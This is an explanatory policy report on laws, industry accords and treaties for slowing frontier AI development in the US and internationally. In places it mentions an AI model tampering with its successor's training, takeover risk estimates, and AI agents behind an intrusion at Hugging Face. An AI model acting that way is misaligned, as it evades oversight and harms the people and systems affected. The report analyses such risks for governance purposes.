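Governments would need new laws to force AI companies to join an industry body, and most would also need new laws to stop a training run. Existing laws mostly let officials find out what a company has built, and sometimes let them keep it off the market.

### What the law allows now

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The 28-day run described earlier would pass that mark on its third day. The developer would then have two weeks to notify the European Commission, and would also have to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

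The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue (nearly $2 billion on revenue of $65 billion) and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, and it gives the Commission no clear power to halt a training run. A company could also train a model in Texas, use it only for its own research and never offer it in Europe.

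California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law and doesn't let the state block a training run or a release. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of revenue for the company above.

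New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban after negotiations with the governor. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, groups both laws with Illinois' SB 315 as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

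Companies can satisfy laws like these with paperwork. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its actual policy. That may be harmless, but it means the document a state receives isn't necessarily the one that guides the company.

US export controls apply to chips and software that leave the country, and to technology that a company shares with foreign nationals in the United States. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed how disruptive these controls can be. A similar order could delay a training run by keeping foreign researchers away from it, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a model in the United States with American staff.

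The Defense Production Act gives the government broader but less certain authority. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh suggests using it to compile a detailed account of the chips in the country. President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 when he ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

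The Act also lets the president direct materials, services and facilities towards national defence. A government lawyer might argue that this power covers moving chips from training to defence work. But no president has used it to stop a training run, and a company would probably sue. The AI Futures Project mentions the Act as a way to control the supply of compute, but its example comes from a fictional scenario.

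| Power | Can it demand information? | Can it block a release? | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, in the EU | No clear power |
| State transparency laws | Yes | No | No |
| US export controls | Yes, about exports | It can block foreign access | Only indirectly |
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Untested | Untested |

The AI Futures Project may be right that a domestic slowdown needs little practical preparation, because the government would have to deal with only a few companies. The law is a bigger obstacle, and the project accepts that Congress may need to approve some of its proposals.

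### Four ways to require a slower pace

The project's August post sets out four options. The team would start with the easiest and move to better ones as the government learned to run them, using either the second or the third but not both.

The easiest option is the temporary pause, in which all compute goes to customers and auditors check that it does. The pause would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data early, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. A pause this strict would leave no compute for safety research. An exception for safety research would help, but somebody would have to decide which research counts.

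The second option sets minimum shares and tries to avoid that decision by making companies publish. A company with 100,000 chips would use at least 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving at most 5,000 for improving its models. The 28-day run would take about 18 months on 5,000 chips. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25,000 safety chips. If it used those chips for capabilities research, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would share the benefit. Auditors with extensive access would check the split and rule on requests to keep code or results secret.

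Having to publish the safety work could make it worse, because a company won't want to run experiments on the code behind its best model if it then has to release that code. The team would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, adjust the exceptions until the work looked useful, and then raise the share to 25%.

Fixed shares also restrict a company less as it buys more chips. If the company's chip count grew fivefold in a year, its 5% share would grow from 5,000 chips to 25,000. The team also expects fixed shares to gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, when it thinks time is less valuable. It wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares, so this option depends on the tests discussed earlier.

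The third option is the nine-month minimum age for models that companies use for AI research. The team likes it partly because the public would usually get a model before the company could use it to build the next one. The rule would also delay by nine months any chance for a model with goals of its own to tamper with its successor.

Auditors would face difficult cases when deciding what counts as AI research. For example, a new model might fix a fault in software that the company uses both to serve customers and to train models. The team would like to exempt safety research and testing, but admits that exemptions might make the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

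The fourth option limits risk directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The company would have to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a limit. The team gives 1% a month as an example.

It gets there by supposing that development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of takeover, and that three companies under this system could reduce the total to about 40% while staying ahead of China. If each company ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total would be

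1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

A monthly risk limit has to get stricter if the slowdown lasts longer, or it will allow more total risk than the government intended. Over 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60%, and keeping the total to 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.57%.

The team concedes that 1% a month is an enormous risk. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over a month, the AI limit would allow about 14,000 times that risk per hour, and the disaster would be much worse.

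A risk limit would reward a company for anything that made its work safer, while the other options reward companies only for going slower. For example, the company could switch to a less efficient design that people understood better, or withdraw a model it caught trying to influence the training of its successor.

But the limit is only as reliable as the estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%. The average is 1.3%, so the company must change something. If the government had not appointed the third assessor, the average would be 0.5% and the company could carry on. Companies would press for lenient assessors, and a government that disliked a company could appoint harsh ones. A limit on compute is harder to use against a single company because every company has to meet the same one.

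In August the team considered a well-run version of this option ideal, but by December it no longer wanted to start with it. Lifland refers readers to the project's newer post, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and nobody yet has a reliable way to turn one into a monthly percentage.

### Amodei's five principles

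Amodei outlined a possible federal law in his essay of 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that it would apply only to frontier companies. It would have five parts:

- Risk assessment: companies would assess a new frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
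- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them.
- A speed limit: companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- Pacing: an agency could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept up.

The speed limit is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's age limit. The project would prefer a legal cap on the compute that companies use to develop new capabilities. The fifth principle would allow this, but Amodei favours thresholds. An auditor can check a cap by counting chips and the hours they run, but a cap restricts harmless improvements as much as dangerous ones. A threshold targets dangerous improvements more precisely, but it needs a capability measure that companies can't easily dispute. Amodei doesn't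 propose values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI.

The waiting period is his most specific proposal, so others have been able to estimate its effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they are still allowed to use. If time horizons double every four months, a model 60 days behind has about 70% of the newest model's horizon.

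Amodei hoped in September that pacing might gain an extra year or two. If the delay is proportional to the wait, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months. Lifland likewise estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates use versions of the same model, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Lifland's figure also assumes that companies would wait after every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of small upgrades without ever waiting. A company could also describe capabilities research as safety work, which the rule exempts. Tech Trenches makes this objection to the 14-day version, under which Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Under a law, an agency could define both terms and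 send an embedded evaluator to check.

Amodei had asked for less in June. He compared frontier models with aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block their deployment, but did not ask for power over training. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The company's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have set a higher bar for government action.

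| | What the government could block | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| June essay | Deployment | Unacceptable risk in four areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Draft bill, leaked in October | A dangerous model, with a federal judge's approval | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| November essay | Release, training and internal use | Unacceptable risk, or safety that falls short at a capability threshold |

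He also wants decisions to follow a well-defined procedure, to avoid arbitrary and secret judgements. Anthropic had good reason to ask for this after the June order. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Mowshowitz likes the first two principles but worries that they would not constrain companies, because a company could easily write a risk report that met the letter of the law.

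Amodei's essay pleased neither side of the debate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, says Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who wants to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence.

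### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred promises to laws. On 29 September the president and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and make sure the models don't hack into systems. Each also agreed to set up an internal team to check these controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

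The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and help choose the tests. The accord also sets no limit on training. However, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

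On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement.

| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for monitoring whether models access systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have the board committee review compliance |

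These dates make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. A reporter can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. Finding out whether the auditor is any good will be much harder, because the accord does not require companies to publish what auditors find.

The accord could still help with a later slowdown, because auditors who already know a company's systems could start checking its use of compute sooner than new auditors could. But an auditor hired to look for hacking won't necessarily see training records, so the government would have to ask for that access separately.

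### Who writes the proposals

Lawmakers rarely write technical bills alone, and people with a stake in the outcome do much of the drafting on frontier AI. The supporters of the antitrust exemption advised its sponsors, MIRI has drafted a treaty, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published legislative proposals in June.

A company can shape a bill by choosing which parts to write in detail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for being most specific about preemption, which would let federal rules override state laws. The proposal gives much less detail on how to measure capabilities, where to set thresholds and who would assess the models. If Congress passed such a law, states would lose their powers immediately, while the federal system meant to replace them would still need years of work.

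Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published eight days later, opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. In October, a confidential draft by the company caused trouble over preemption. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained the draft, and that a company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* points out that the draft would in effect have made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

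Furious safety advocates told Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. California's SB 53 also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but to define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for and report on. The draft bill instead used them to determine when the government could step in, so officials would have had to show that a disaster of that size was close.

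UA.News cites a Semafor report that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including the part on state laws. By the end of November, Amodei had written that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News also cites, doubts that Anthropic is capturing its regulators, because capture usually happens slowly and in private, while people are debating AI regulation in public. But Anthropic had kept this draft confidential, and it promised changes only after somebody leaked it. Public argument seems to restrain companies, provided the public can see the text.

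### Letters, hearings and borrowed staff

Employees can reach lawmakers without their employer's lobbyists. The July letter got a lot of attention, but the accord the White House negotiated two months later mentions none of the tools its signatories had requested. Open letters seem more effective at making a subject respectable than at getting a particular policy adopted.

Hearings let lawmakers ask their own questions. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang was due to appear before three House panels in private and a Senate committee in public in the first week of December, as Congress considered the chip bills that Amodei supports. But executives know far more about their companies than the lawmakers questioning them do. Marsh thinks that as of 2025, only a handful of people in the federal government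 understood what the AI companies were trying to build.

He suggests that Congress set up a two-year joint select committee on advanced AI, with members from both chambers, specialist staff and the power to subpoena company leaders and confidential documents. Existing committees have too much other work, and AI spans all their jurisdictions.

Federal agencies have trouble hiring specialists because even non-profits can usually pay more. Marsh recommends secondments, in which a university or non-profit lends someone to the government and pays most of the salary. This is quick and cheap, but it gives influence to whoever can afford to lend people. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed AI specialists in congressional offices and agencies, largely with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research. Critics complained in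 2023 that this gave one donor's view of the risks too much weight in Washington.

People also move between government and the companies, as Dean Ball and Paul Christiano have done. An agency that can't hire people with this experience won't understand the models it tests. But officials who hope to work at a company later have a reason not to upset it. A rule that made them wait a year or two before joining a company they had regulated would reduce this problem.

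### Money

Companies have to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta's total covers many subjects besides AI, so these figures don't show how much anyone spent to influence pacing.

Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants one national AI framework instead of separate state laws, and said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta committed about $65 million to its own committees, mainly for state races.

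On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such non-profits don't generally have to name their donors, so the public knows about this gift because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

All these figures date from early in the campaign or before it, and they don't add up to a total for either side. They show that companies on both sides have enough money to influence a congressional primary, where a few million dollars is a lot. A candidate may also keep quiet about AI to avoid becoming a target, and voting records don't show that kind of influence.

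Donors, too, can support some limits on AI and oppose others. Brockman has helped to fund a campaign against state regulation, and in November he wrote with Altman that the industry needs limits on how capable AI becomes. He could consistently want national limits but not state ones. But if the campaign against state laws succeeds before Congress passes anything, the companies will face neither state nor national limits.

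### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and will take over in January. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that lawmakers are preparing for a new debate on AI regulation when control changes. The new majority will choose which bills get hearings and which executives have to testify.

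Democrats won't be able to pass a pacing law by themselves. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and President Trump can veto anything that passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a law would need many Republican votes or his consent. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Casar and Sanders want a permanent ban, and others may distrust any plan the companies support.

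Congress can still do some useful things without the president's signature. A committee can subpoena records of how much compute a company spends on training and on safety, which no state law now requires it to publish. Both chambers could also create Marsh's joint committee by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. Provisions that Trump dislikes could go into the annual defence bill, as the chip measures did this year, if he wouldn't veto the whole bill over them. A requirement to report large training runs might become law that way, but a power to stop them probably wouldn't.

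## Would restraint in one country survive competition from others?

A US law can't stop a company in China from training a model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, told CNBC on 20 November, "We must stay ahead." He blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and argued that the best defence is "for our labs to continue at the frontier". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes President Trump's shorter version, "whoever wins SI wins". SI, short for superintelligence, is the administration's name for AI in general.

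The objection is strongest against a long halt in one country. If only American companies stopped, others would eventually build the models they had declined to build. How soon depends on how far behind Chinese companies are and how much they rely on American work to keep up.

### How far behind is China?

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by counting the months a Chinese model takes to match a score first reached by an American one. Epoch AI has done this with its capabilities index. Epoch and the UK AI Security Institute have also estimated how far open models trail the best closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so these estimates are a rough guide to the same gap.

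The AI Futures Project and a MIRI team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, have also estimated how long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped. The MIRI team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the draft treaty that Barnett starts from.

| Estimate | What it describes | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
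| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models behind the frontier | About 3 on average | Test scores |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open models behind closed ones | 4 to 8 | Test scores |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Test scores |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | China's lag in capabilities | 4 to 8 | Judgement |
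| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Time to catch up if the US halted | About 12 | Judgement |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Time to catch up if the US paused | About 6 | Judgement |

The measured figures are almost a year old and cover only models that outsiders can test. The real gap may be wider, because American companies wait a while before releasing their newest models and Chinese developers may train theirs more heavily for the tests.

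The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If time horizons double every four months, a model seven months behind has about 30% of the leader's horizon.

### How much time would an American halt buy?

The AI Futures Project's two figures differ because it thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that American researchers discovered. Chinese companies could also steal models or methods. If American AI stopped advancing, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too.

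Suppose that China is L months behind, and that without new American work its companies would advance at a fraction s of their present speed. They would catch up after

L / s

months. With a lag of six months, s = 1 gives the six months that Scher and colleagues expect, and s = 1/2 gives a year. If the lag is anywhere from four to eight months, the project's estimate of a year implies that s is between one-third and two-thirds. Nobody has measured s, so the estimate is an informed guess about how much Chinese companies depend on American ones.

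The guess may be too generous. A halt in training would leave existing American models on sale, and Chinese companies could keep distilling them until their own models were nearly as good. The lack of new American work would hinder them most after that, when they had to advance on their own. China might therefore draw level less than a year after a halt, but take longer to get far ahead.

A slowdown would preserve the American lead for longer than a halt. If American companies continued at a fraction u of their present speed and Chinese companies advanced at a fraction s of that same speed, China would close a lead of L months in L / (s − u) months. With a six-month lead and s = 1/2, the lead would last 12 months under a halt and 24 months if American companies slowed to a quarter of their present speed. If they slowed to half speed, China would never catch up. The slowdown figures are optimistic,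 because Chinese companies would have more to copy if American ones kept working, and s would rise.

Theft could matter more than any of this. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign government's hackers. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead produces almost no lead. The team therefore thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead when models become superhuman. A law that only limited training wouldn't guarantee those security improvements.

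The United States could also speed up again if China was about to overtake it. Officials would have to decide early, since a large training run takes weeks or months, but the option makes a slowdown of a few months much less risky than Bessent's argument suggests. It doesn't help with a slowdown of several years. Barnett concludes that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification, because economic and military pressure would otherwise push a cautious country back into the race.

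### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The two countries would start as the only members of its executive council, and other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues think a deal between the two alone would also eventually fail, because the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

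Under the draft, anyone could do a training run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. Some models that anyone can already download took more compute than the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The draft sets a low limit because no one knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

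Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier examples, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. The rule works well against one owner with one cluster. But 60 such clusters working together could reach the upper threshold in a month if they lost no efficiency, so the agreement also has to restrict research that makes this kind of training easier.

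At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant devices for the chips so that it could later allow more uses with fewer inspections. The United States and China could also gather their own evidence.

The authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. One reason they propose it anyway is that progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Another jump like that could make the thresholds obsolete before anyone could lower them. The restrictions would still allow specialised AI, such as self-driving cars.

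The coalition would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for countries outside the agreement. It could then use sanctions and visa bans, and finally whatever means it had to "disrupt, slow, or impede" development. That wording could cover sabotage or even force. Such a threat might frighten a small country, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could safely use force to make the other comply.

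This is a serious weakness because the chips would still exist. If a country with a million monitored chips expelled the inspectors, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days at the speed used above. The authors considered a stricter plan that would dismantle the chips and their supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected it because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they hope good verification and a strong will to enforce the rules would be enough.

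They concede other drawbacks. The world would go without useful new AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspectors might learn secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also misuse the power to watch chips and researchers. The authors reply that the present course is a greater danger to freedom, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. This reply depends on superintelligence being fairly close. Someone who expects it in 50 years would expect decades of surveillance with little benefit.

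The restrictions would end only when the danger had passed. One possible test is whether researchers had consistently solved problems with making AI do what people intend for years. The authors think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

They don't expect governments to sign all this soon. Their staged version starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions later. Marsh suggests that the United States and China first tell each other about their AI progress and let each other verify what happens in their large data centres. This step would limit neither country, and each government would learn whether it could trust the other's inspectors even if the later stages never came.

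### How rivals inspected each other's missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections that had once seemed impossible. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory also made a permitted missile that had a part much like one in a banned missile. The Americans installed an X-ray machine to tell the two missiles apart without opening their containers.

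Military secrecy is less of an obstacle to inspections than it may seem. Barnett fears that countries would refuse to let inspectors see chips at military sites, but under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia each allowed up to 18 inspections a year, including at nuclear missile bases. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the covered warheads on it, which revealed the number that the treaty limited but not the weapons' design. Telling training from inference without reading a company's data is a similar problem.

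The comparison with nuclear missiles fails in several ways. A data centre can switch from inference to training in minutes, whereas a missile can't become a different weapon overnight. Most AI chips also belong to companies that earn money from them, so inspectors would have to work without shutting down a profitable industry, a constraint that missile inspectors didn't face.

Cheating on an AI agreement could also bring a much larger reward than cheating on a nuclear arms treaty. New START let each side deploy 1,550 warheads. A country that secretly deployed 50 more would have broken the treaty, but the other side could still have destroyed it in retaliation for an attack. If a hidden data centre produced the first AI system able to take over AI research, a small violation might give the cheater a decisive lead. An AI agreement would therefore need to catch smaller violations than a missile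 treaty, using much less tested methods.

Inspections can also miss what a country doesn't declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s but discovered its secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then sought broader powers to look for undeclared sites. Even a treaty with good inspections can end. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

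The two superpowers also had roughly equal arsenals when they made these deals. In AI the United States is ahead, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The country that is ahead may not want to give up its advantage, and the country behind may think a freeze would make its disadvantage permanent.

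### What export controls do to a deal

Export controls on chips widen the American lead, which gives American companies more time to slow down safely. They also change what each country would lose by refusing an agreement. Marsh is unsure whether the overall effect is good, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project disagree about it.

Some invented payoffs show why. Suppose a verified slowdown is worth 5 to each country, and racing is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. China refuses the slowdown. If export controls cut the value of racing to 3 for China and raise it to 4.5 for the United States, both prefer the slowdown. But if racing had been worth 4 to each country from the start, both would have agreed without controls. If controls then raised the value of racing to 6 for the United States, it would refuse unless China offered something else worth more than 1, such as a trade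 concession.

So the effect of controls depends on which government is more reluctant to slow down, and at the moment neither is offering to. Controls that make racing look safe to the US government would be counterproductive if the US turned out to be the more reluctant of the two.

The controls also make an agreement harder to verify. Marsh points out that they encourage smuggling, which keeps chips off any register, and push China to make its own. China is already buying fewer American chips than it could. The best chip its companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as seeing a "paucity of orders" while China develops its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time for a deal while most of the world's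 best chips come from a few factories that both governments know about.

Marsh prefers controls on chipmaking equipment, which slow China's progress towards its own supply, though he worries that China may eventually build a stronger equipment industry in response. He would also let China buy more chips if the chips contained hardware that helped to verify an agreement. This would give Beijing a reason to accept monitoring, but Beijing would have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. China would be more likely to accept a monitoring device that both countries had designed and inspected than one that Congress had ordered.

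The dispute is getting worse. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced its rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump has suggested selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

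Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said in May that AI talks might go better if the US and Chinese governments discussed chip exports in separate meetings (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). That may work for talks about accidents, but it couldn't work for a limit on training, because the negotiators would have to agree on how many chips each country had and who could monitor them.

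### What China has said about restraint

Chinese officials talk about control and cooperation more than about speed, though a government could do so and still race. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that in September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with the United States an important pathway and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI.

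At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers called for a red line against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. The signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a Turing Award winner. That September, participants in the same series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, called for research into how states could verify developers' safety claims and potentially one another's. The American employees made a similar request in July 2026. The Chinese scientists were speaking for themselves, but their participation shows that some people in China had already thought about verification and would be familiar with the idea if the United States proposed it.

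### The US–China AI dialogue

In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold an official AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry says the first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced another round for November and a communication channel for AI incidents. The US administration, however, described the November round as the first.

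On 10 November Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This may be the most useful item on the agenda for a later slowdown, because two countries can't enforce a capability threshold if they disagree about how to measure capability.

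The incident channel has made less visible progress. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He is probably right about the order. In July, OpenAI didn't trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Even with a hotline, the US government could not have told China whose agents they were until OpenAI knew.

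At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes beyond Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also haven't defined a major military action, so each could claim to be complying whatever it did.

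None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but at the summit he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". McGuire had already said after the September meeting that such modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, who led the September round, also lead the trade negotiations. This gives the dialogue senior attention but ties it to the trade dispute. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the two countries don't extend it, the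 officials who are supposed to warn each other about runaway AI agents will also be fighting over tariffs.
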